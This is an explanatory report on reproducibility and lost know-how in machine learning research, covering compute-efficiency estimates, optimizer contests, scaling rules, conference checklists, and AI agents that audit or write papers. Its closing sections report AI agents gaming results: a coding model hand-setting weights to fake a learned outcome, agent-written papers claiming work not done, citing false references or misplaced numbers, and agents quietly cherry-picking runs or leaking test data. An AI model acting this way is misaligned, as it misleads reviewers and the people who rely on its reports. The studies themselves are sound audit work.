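They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the compute budget. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The table shows their estimates from extending these trends to a typical large compute budget for 2023.

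| Change | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer, with Kaplan's rule | 352 times |
| From Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's | 3.7 times |
| All the other changes together | 2.6 times |

Together, these gains multiply to a factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, where such gains add up, the first two changes account for 88% of the total. Correcting Kaplan's rule apparently brought more than all the smaller changes combined. This assumes developers had been following his rule, which Gundlach and colleagues say is unclear for many models.

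The LSTMs in these experiments had at most 20.5 million weights, and Ho describes the result as a heroic extrapolation across five orders of magnitude of computation. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the trend. Ho quotes a gain of 2.23 times a year from an earlier version of the paper, while the current version gives about 2.1. The lower rate roughly halves the total gain over 11 years.

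Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both designs, but they think a much more thorough search might have helped the LSTM. The field spent years learning how to scale up transformers, and nobody has put similar effort into LSTMs. Some of the 352-fold difference could therefore come from this experience with transformers.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from better methods and better data. They combined model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and tested the resulting small models on ten sets of mostly multiple-choice questions. Better text brought a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. This doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who measured loss on a fixed kind of text, which doesn't count gains from choosing better text.

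*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argued that data was the main source of progress. But Millidge also saw signs that new network designs and optimizers, including Muon, were starting to contribute more than they had between 2022 and 2024.

Estimates of the overall rate of progress are even less certain. Including margins of error, the estimates Ho collected range from a factor of about 1.1 to a factor of 300 a year. They are too imprecise to show whether missing know-how has slowed the field by a fifth.

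### What the many small improvements are worth

If a few large changes account for most of the gains, it may not matter much that many published improvements fail when other people try them. Most would save little computation even if they worked, and combining them would save less than the sum of their separate savings. A company can ignore a hundred papers on small changes and lose little, as long as it adopts the transformer and divides its budget sensibly.

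But small changes do more than improve efficiency. Patel and Han think the main value of better recipes was that they made very large training runs possible. As models grow, gradients can explode, memory can run out and training can become too slow. Gundlach and colleagues likewise note that some changes with modest gains in their tests make training more stable. Small experiments can't measure much of the benefit of preventing a failure that happens only in large models. Much of the folk knowledge about warm-up, clipping and starting weights helps prevent such failures, so the gains in these studies probably understate its value.

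It is also hard to predict which changes will have large effects. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might even do worse than the alternatives in small models but better in big ones. A researcher with only a few chips would have good reason to drop such a method.

Suppose only two of a thousand new ideas will bring large gains, and researchers have a 10% chance of dropping each idea because details are missing. They will drop about a hundred ideas, nearly all of them minor, but there is a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²) that they drop at least one of the two important ones. Lost know-how could therefore have almost no effect on progress most of the time but occasionally slow it enormously.

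Important ideas may be harder to lose. Narang, Fedus and colleagues argued that a really useful improvement shouldn't depend much on hyperparameters, and the transformer worked for many people. The better rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and training data is a counterexample. At large scales, following it helped as much as using several times the computation, but experiments on small models with the wrong warm-up and batch size pointed to a different rule.

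### Whether people at leading laboratories read papers

According to a Chinese account by 机器之心, an OpenAI researcher said publicly in August 2026 that people at the leading laboratories hardly read papers anymore, and complained of too much exaggeration and fabrication at the three top conferences. The discussion had begun with an ICLR paper whose results seemed too good to explain.

机器之心 finds the remark understandable. Many important advances in large language models no longer appear as papers, and someone at OpenAI has more computing power, faster feedback from experiments and many unpublished results, so they can test an idea directly without having to rely on results reported by people they don't know.

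One critic replied that the companies benefit from academic research and then make it harder for others to do the same. They hire university researchers, build on knowledge that academics made public and outbid universities for chips. The critic said that they also submit less and less of their own work to peer review, and then dismiss academic research as mostly a scam.

The outlet adds that the same companies still use conference papers to decide whom to hire. Goldman (2026), in *Fortune*, also describes NeurIPS as a prime place for laboratories to recruit, where a strong showing can lead directly to a job offer. If recruiters value papers that their colleagues don't read, authors have a reason to write papers that look impressive whether or not anyone can use them.

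The researcher's claim is one person's impression, and some evidence points against it. The newsletter ExoBrain reports that Alibaba's model Qwen3-Next already used a technique presented at NeurIPS in 2025. But companies can present their own methods at conferences, so this doesn't prove that Alibaba's staff read other people's papers. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5 adopted Muon, which came from outside their companies, but its inventors had released it in a blog post. People at these companies may well follow public research closely while paying little attention to conferences.

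Much less flows in the other direction. ExoBrain quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who told the *Financial Times*, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." The transformer accounts for most of the gain in Gundlach and colleagues' estimate. If a company found something equally important today and kept it secret, researchers elsewhere might have to rediscover it.

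Outsiders therefore have a harder job than the OpenAI researcher, because they depend more on published papers and can run fewer experiments to find out which ones are right. A company may know from its own tests that a popular method stops helping in large models, while university groups keep refining it. Outsiders also benefit less from the advances that become public. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at a very small budget, better methods may have brought only about a 20-fold gain over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain they would expect from better chips.

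Fast progress at a few companies is weak evidence that unreliable papers do no harm, because these companies can make up for them with their own experiments. Outsiders can't see how much those experiments cost.

### How one could measure the waste

To find out whether lost know-how slows the field, someone would need to measure how much work researchers waste because of it. A random sample of research groups would have to log every experiment's purpose, settings and computation used, and others could then check whether another group had already tried the same thing. Published papers wouldn't be enough, since most of the wasted work never becomes a paper.

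Repeating an experiment can be useful, because an independent attempt can reveal a mistake in the first one. It makes sense to count a repeat as waste only if the group repeating it would have done something else had it known about the earlier result.

The effect on progress also depends on how much extra research effort helps. Suppose researchers waste a share w of their effort, and the speed of progress is proportional to useful effort raised to the power λ. Ending the waste would multiply the speed of progress by (1/(1 − w))^λ. If w is 30% and λ is 1, progress would be 43% faster. If λ is 0.3, because computing power or something else mainly limits progress, it would be only about 11% faster. Nobody has measured w for deep learning, and estimates of how research effort turns into progress are very uncertain.

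This calculation leaves out how much progress slows when researchers use a worse method for years because they overlooked a better one. They can estimate that slowdown only after someone finds the better method. For Kaplan's rule, they could use the sizes and token counts of models trained between 2020 and 2022 to compare each model's expected loss with the loss expected under Hoffmann's rule for the same compute budget.

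An experiment could measure the value of some missing know-how more directly. Researchers could ask many groups to make the same published method work in a new network, and give half of them, chosen at random, the inventors' full record of failed settings and practical advice. If these groups needed 60 hours of computing on average and the others needed 100, the missing information would account for 40% of the computing the others used. The test wouldn't capture skills that the inventors can't put into words, and running it on the largest models would require companies to open their private records.

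## Whether shared tests, conference rules and AI auditors help

Researchers are already trying to reduce the harm done by lost know-how, though they don't yet know how large it is. Some have set up contests in which tuning counts as part of a method, or found rules for copying settings from small networks to large ones. Conferences have introduced checklists and begun to present reproductions alongside other papers. Most recently, AI agents have started to compare papers with their code. Each remedy addresses only some of the problems. A contest may show which optimizer is fastest, for example, without making any paper's results easier to reproduce.

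### A contest with a fixed tuning budget

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) argues that progress on training algorithms had stalled because researchers had no convincing way to compare them. It introduces AlgoPerf, a test developed by a working group of MLCommons, an organization that runs AI benchmarks. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of the first competition, which drew 18 entries from 10 teams.

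Each entry has to train eight networks for tasks such as translation and speech recognition, all on the same type of machine. The organizers fix the data, the network and a target score for each task, and measure how long the entry takes to reach the target. Contestants can change the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and how the program picks its batches. Unlike in the NanoGPT speedrun, they can't change the network.

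In one division, contestants must submit the same hyperparameter search range for all eight tasks. The organizers try five settings from it and count only the fastest run. They run this search five times with different seeds and take the median time. An entry gets a valid time only if at least three of the five searches reach the target. The other division has no separate trials, and any time a program spends tuning itself counts as training time.

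These rules make it hard for a method that works only at a few settings to win. If an optimizer works at only one in fifty of the settings in its range, the chance that at least three of the five searches succeed is under 1%. An inventor who knows which settings work can submit a narrower range, but then that knowledge is in the entry and other people can copy it.

Distributed Shampoo won the first division. Unlike Adam, this optimizer accounts for how the gradients of different weights are related. It trained the networks about 28% faster on average than the organizers' tuned baseline, a variant of AdamW. The figure is approximate because the organizers counted any network that missed its target as having reached it at the time limit. According to a post that Schaeffer and colleagues cite, ICLR had rejected Distributed Shampoo in 2021. If so, the contest gave a useful method a second chance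 that didn't depend on reviewers' opinions.

In the self-tuning division, Schedule Free AdamW was the only entry to beat the baseline, by about 8%. It was also about 10% faster than the first division's baseline on the seven networks that both could train, even though that baseline had five tries at each network.

The winners did well mainly because they trained most of the networks reliably. Distributed Shampoo was the fastest on only two of the eight networks, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest entry. Only one entry, which didn't win, could reliably train the ResNet image network. A paper that tested only translation or only the ResNet would therefore have named a different winner.

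Contestants could use either of two software libraries, JAX and PyTorch, so the organizers also had to deal with incidental differences between them. The libraries differed in their default starting weights and in the value of the small constant in the layers that rescale signals. Their speeds could differ by as much as 60%, more than twice the winner's advantage, until the organizers rewrote parts of the programs and got most of the speed differences down to 12% or less.

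Scoring the entries took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight GPUs each, or more than five years on a single machine, so few authors could do the same for one paper. The tasks didn't include a language model that generates text, so the results don't show whether Distributed Shampoo would save time on one.

Kasimbeg and colleagues want researchers who publish a new optimizer to include a range of settings and a procedure for searching it. This would take far fewer resources than a contest, and it would help someone whose first five tries have failed decide whether to make a sixth. They acknowledge that a contest can measure only a particular implementation of an idea. A sound idea can lose because its inventor chose a bad range of settings.

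### Copying settings from a small network to a large one

People who can train a large model only once often tune a small one and copy its settings. This can fail because the best settings change with size. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, trained a simple image classifier with between 256 and 8,192 units in each hidden layer. The best learning rate shifted about tenfold over this range, and the smallest network's best rate worked very badly in the largest. Someone who tested a new idea on the small network, then tried it on the large one with the same learning rate, could easily have concluded that the idea didn't work at scale.

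Yang and colleagues' solution, maximal update parametrization, is a set of rules for changing the starting weights and learning rates as the layers get wider. A tiny network with one input x, n hidden units and one output shows why such rules are needed. Hidden unit i multiplies the input by a weight uᵢ, and the output layer multiplies the result by vᵢ and adds up all n products. The output is therefore

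x(u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ).

With ordinary starting weights, each uᵢ has a variance of 1 and each vᵢ a variance of 1/n. The gradient for vᵢ is proportional to uᵢ, so a step of SGD adds θuᵢ to vᵢ, where θ is a number that doesn't grow with the width. This changes the output by

θx(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²) ≈ θnx.

The step also changes the uᵢ, but this has a much smaller effect. One step therefore moves the output by about 256θx at width 256 and about 8,192θx at width 8,192, 32 times as far. A learning rate that suits the narrow network is far too high for the wide one.

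Under the new rules, each vᵢ starts with a variance of 1/n² and has its learning rate divided by n, while the learning rate for each uᵢ is multiplied by n. The changes to the vᵢ and the changes to the uᵢ now each move the output by about θx, for a total of about 2θx at any width. When Yang and colleagues applied the rules to their image classifier, the learning rate that was best with 128 units was also best with 8,192.

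They then tuned a language model with 40 million weights and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took only 7% as much computation as training the large model. The large model beat the published scores of the GPT-3 model of the same size. The copied settings were good, but they may not explain the whole improvement, because the two models may have differed in other ways.

Like Moonshot's formula for Muon, these rules replace some experienced guesswork with something anyone can copy. But weight decay and other settings that keep a network from memorizing its data don't carry over. Adam's epsilon may not either, since *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* found that very large models can need a smaller value than usual. The mathematical argument covers only width. For depth, batch size and length of training, Yang and colleagues relied on experiments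 with transformers, and they caution that the settings may not suit different data or tasks.

### Checklists and published reproductions

Contests and scaling rules help people who develop methods, but they don't make an ordinary paper more complete. NeurIPS tried to make papers more complete in 2019 with a reproducibility program, which Joelle Pineau and colleagues described in a 2021 report. Its checklist asks authors to describe their experimental procedures and computing resources. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) reports that some reviewers said the answers helped them assess papers.

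The program may have contributed to that year's large rise in the share of NeurIPS papers with public code, but researchers were sharing more code anyway, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the two effects. AuditOwl's check of papers from 2025 also showed that public code can be incomplete.

Authors' answers on a checklist may be wrong or too generous. NeurIPS tested an AI assistant that compares the answers with the paper but doesn't run the code. Dong and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers rewrote the checklist explanations but not the papers, and the assistant's evaluations became more favorable.

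Pineau also started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge in 2018, in which people choose a published paper and try to reproduce its results. It attracted many students, and the University of Amsterdam built a course around it. Researchers had less reason to take part, because a reproduction offers no new method and seldom earns much credit. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes how the organizers gradually added rewards. They arranged for journals to publish the reproductions, held a separate conference in 2025, and secured an official NeurIPS track in 2026.

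The track considers only studies that the journal TMLR has already accepted. MLRC (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, including the critique of min-p. Their authors will present them in Sydney on 10 December. Two of the 16 examine the same fairness method, FACTER, and another two examine the same work on interpreting small networks.

The new track may make reproductions more respectable, but the main track accepts thousands of papers a year, so a track this small hardly changes the chance that anyone will check a particular paper. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* also describes the track as an experiment and excludes the track's papers from the conference proceedings.

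### A track for refutations

A result can be reproducible and still mislead. Schaeffer and colleagues mention several papers that predicted a rapid decline in generative models as developers train them on the output of earlier models. In those experiments, each new model learned only from the output of the one before it. When other researchers kept real data in the training set, the models got little or no worse. Rerunning the original experiments wouldn't have revealed that their assumption was unrealistic.

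This is why the track they proposed in 2025 would cover "Refutations and Critiques" as well as reproductions. A journal can print a correction or force a retraction, whereas a machine learning conference usually leaves both to the authors. Under the proposal, reviewers would assess each critique and the original authors could respond. The conference would then link accepted critiques to the papers they criticize, since readers might otherwise miss them. One critique in the online journal *Distill* has only 2% as many citations as the paper it disputes.

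Schaeffer and colleagues discuss the objection that conferences already accept some critiques in their main tracks. One such critique, which questioned years of progress in reinforcement learning, won an award. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that reviewers are often indifferent to criticism of work they don't care about, though their evidence is anecdotal.

A special track could also attract petty or hostile submissions. Its proposers want reviewers to reject any that only dispute who deserves credit or criticize minor details. That rule could exclude some useful complaints about prior art, perhaps including Orabona's about D-Adaptation.

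Refutations can be wrong too. Researchers who had disputed a defense against manipulated inputs later found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. In the ICML 2026 reproductions, the organizers withdrew one refutation after finding out that it had compared running times in different units. These cases support giving the original authors a chance to reply before a refutation is published.

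NeurIPS's new track provides part of what Schaeffer and colleagues wanted. It invites failed reproductions, and it gave an award to their critique of min-p, which they had written as a sample submission for their proposal. But the track is for studies of reproducibility, and neither the call for papers nor the announcement mentions linking a critique to the original paper. Readers of the original may still not learn of the dispute.

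### AI agents that check code before publication

Most reproductions and critiques appear after publication, when the authors may have moved on to other work. At STAI-X 2026, a small machine learning conference, Dong and colleagues used AI agents to check all 36 accepted papers before publication. A paper with unresolved problems could not appear in the proceedings.

The authors filled in a checklist that gave, for each table or figure of results, the command that produces it, the expected running time and how closely the output should match. An agent then had up to 30 minutes to check each result, and people decided which problems to raise with the authors.

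Dong and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented paper that reports an error of 0.80, while its code gives 0.64. The fictional authors realize that the code calculates the mean squared error but should also take its square root. They correct the code, the agent reruns it and gets 0.80, and a reviewer closes the case.

The agents examined 133 results and produced output for 48. Most of the 85 failures didn't show that the authors had done anything wrong. The code might have needed more than 30 minutes, or the authors might have explained that their data were private. Only 17 of the failures led to a request for a correction or explanation. So did three results for which the code ran but its output was incomplete or didn't match the paper. Code was missing in 14 of these 20 cases, and nine of those 14 were in a single paper.

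All ten groups of authors who received requests updated their code, and the conference eventually closed all 20 cases, but that doesn't mean anyone reproduced all 20 results. In nine cases, the agent successfully ran the code. In six, it only confirmed that the authors had supplied what was missing. People settled the other five, three after more explanation from the authors.

The audit was therefore good at getting authors to supply missing code while they still had a strong reason to do so. It provides less evidence that the papers are correct, because limits on time and computing prevented a full check of about half the results. Dong and colleagues also had no list of known errors to test the agents against, so we can't tell how many problems the agents missed.

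The authors' checklist answers influenced what the agents looked for. Dong and colleagues repeated the check on 39 results, three times with the completed checklists and three times with blank ones. The agents requested action from the authors in 58% of checks with completed checklists and 72% with blank ones. Some of this difference is useful, since a good explanation can make a request unnecessary.

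But a checklist can lead an agent away from a problem. The authors had given instructions for assembling one table from saved results, and all three agents with the checklist did only that. One agent without it examined how the authors had generated their data and found that the code used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

MLSys, a conference on computer systems for machine learning, tried something similar in 2026. According to Dong and colleagues, authors fixed or explained the problems an agent had found, and the agent checked their responses. For some papers, it read the authors' training logs instead of repeating the training. Reading a log takes much less computation, but it can't show whether another run would reach the same score.

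These audits address missing code and mismatches between papers and programs, but they do much less about unfair comparisons. If a group tuned its own method much more than the baseline, an agent could reproduce every number in the table and the comparison would still be misleading.

### Training an agent to rebuild experiments

When a paper's code isn't available, an agent has to work out for itself what the paper leaves out. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), Falck, Sabri and colleagues trained an agent called Faraday to do this. They made 310 tasks from 100 papers by removing one figure of results at a time. Faraday had an hour and one seventh of a GPU to recreate the missing figure, running a smaller version of the experiment if necessary.

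Faraday is a model with 27 billion weights that directs a much larger coding model, GPT-5.5. It learned from 242 tasks based on machine learning papers. An AI judge scored each attempt on criteria including how well it tested the paper's claim and whether the agent had cheated. The other 68 tasks came from papers that apply AI to the sciences. On 60% of these, Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone.

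In one training task, a recurrent network had to learn to produce regular pulses. When the first training attempts failed, the coding model began to set the weights by hand, which would have produced the right picture without showing that a network could learn the task. Faraday stopped it and found training settings that worked. People usually need folk knowledge to find such settings, so practice on many different papers may be one way to acquire it.

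The scores depend on a judge whose rankings often differ from those of experts. Falck and colleagues found that the judge and the experts put about 60% of pairs of attempts in the same order, an average agreement of 0.19 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Two experts agreed with each other only a little more, on 65% of pairs, or 0.30. Falck and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which this judge and a simpler one disagreed, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be better. Still, if experts disagree this much about what makes a good replication, an agent's score isn't enough to establish whether a paper is reproducible.

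If Faraday failed to reproduce a result, that would also be weak evidence against the paper, because an effect that appears after weeks of training on many chips may not appear after an hour on part of one chip.

### Papers that their own files don't support

Agents can also write papers, and these can have the same faults. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three agents from early 2026 wrote 117 computer science papers. An AI reviewer that read only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the 5.42 it gave human submissions to ICLR 2025. When AI reviewers could also inspect the code and results, the three agents' average scores fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points.

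Zhang and colleagues then compared the papers with the files by hand.

| Agent | Paper and files disagreed | False or incorrect references | Too few experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Claude Code | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Kimi Code | 77% | 72% | 82% |

Of the three agents, Codex reported its work most accurately, but it often did too little work to support a conclusion. All three tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when they mentioned newer ones in their papers.

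More recent agents still have trouble. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents 15 open problems from fields such as plasma physics and chemistry. Of the 135 resulting papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because an agent claimed work it hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. One fault was enough to fail a paper. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing on 11 of the 15 problems, but it was also the judge.

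Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had a judge based on another company's model recheck 30 of these papers, and it passed twice as many. They also traced 256 numbers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong run, experiment or measure. A program that only checked whether a number appeared in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misplaced numbers.

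Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe another study, by Owen, in which agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, and little of the claimed improvement remained after Owen corrected for it. People also pick the best of several trials, but an agent can run many more with little effort of its own.

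An auditor that only reruns the code will miss some of these problems. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 96 projects from an automated research system and found 28 in which the code didn't match the report. Some used a different method from the one reported, for example, and others let the model see test data. Eight of the 28 still reproduced the reported numbers. The paper's auditing agent, which reads the code as well as running it, caught 23 of the 28 but also wrongly flagged 16 of the other 68.

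We can't tell from these audits whether agents write less reliable papers than people do, because audits of human papers have used different tests. Agents' work may be easier to check. Lee and colleagues saved all the files that each agent produced, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues could trace a number to the wrong run. Human authors seldom publish such complete records. If they did, reviewers could count how many settings the authors had tried for their own method and for the baseline.
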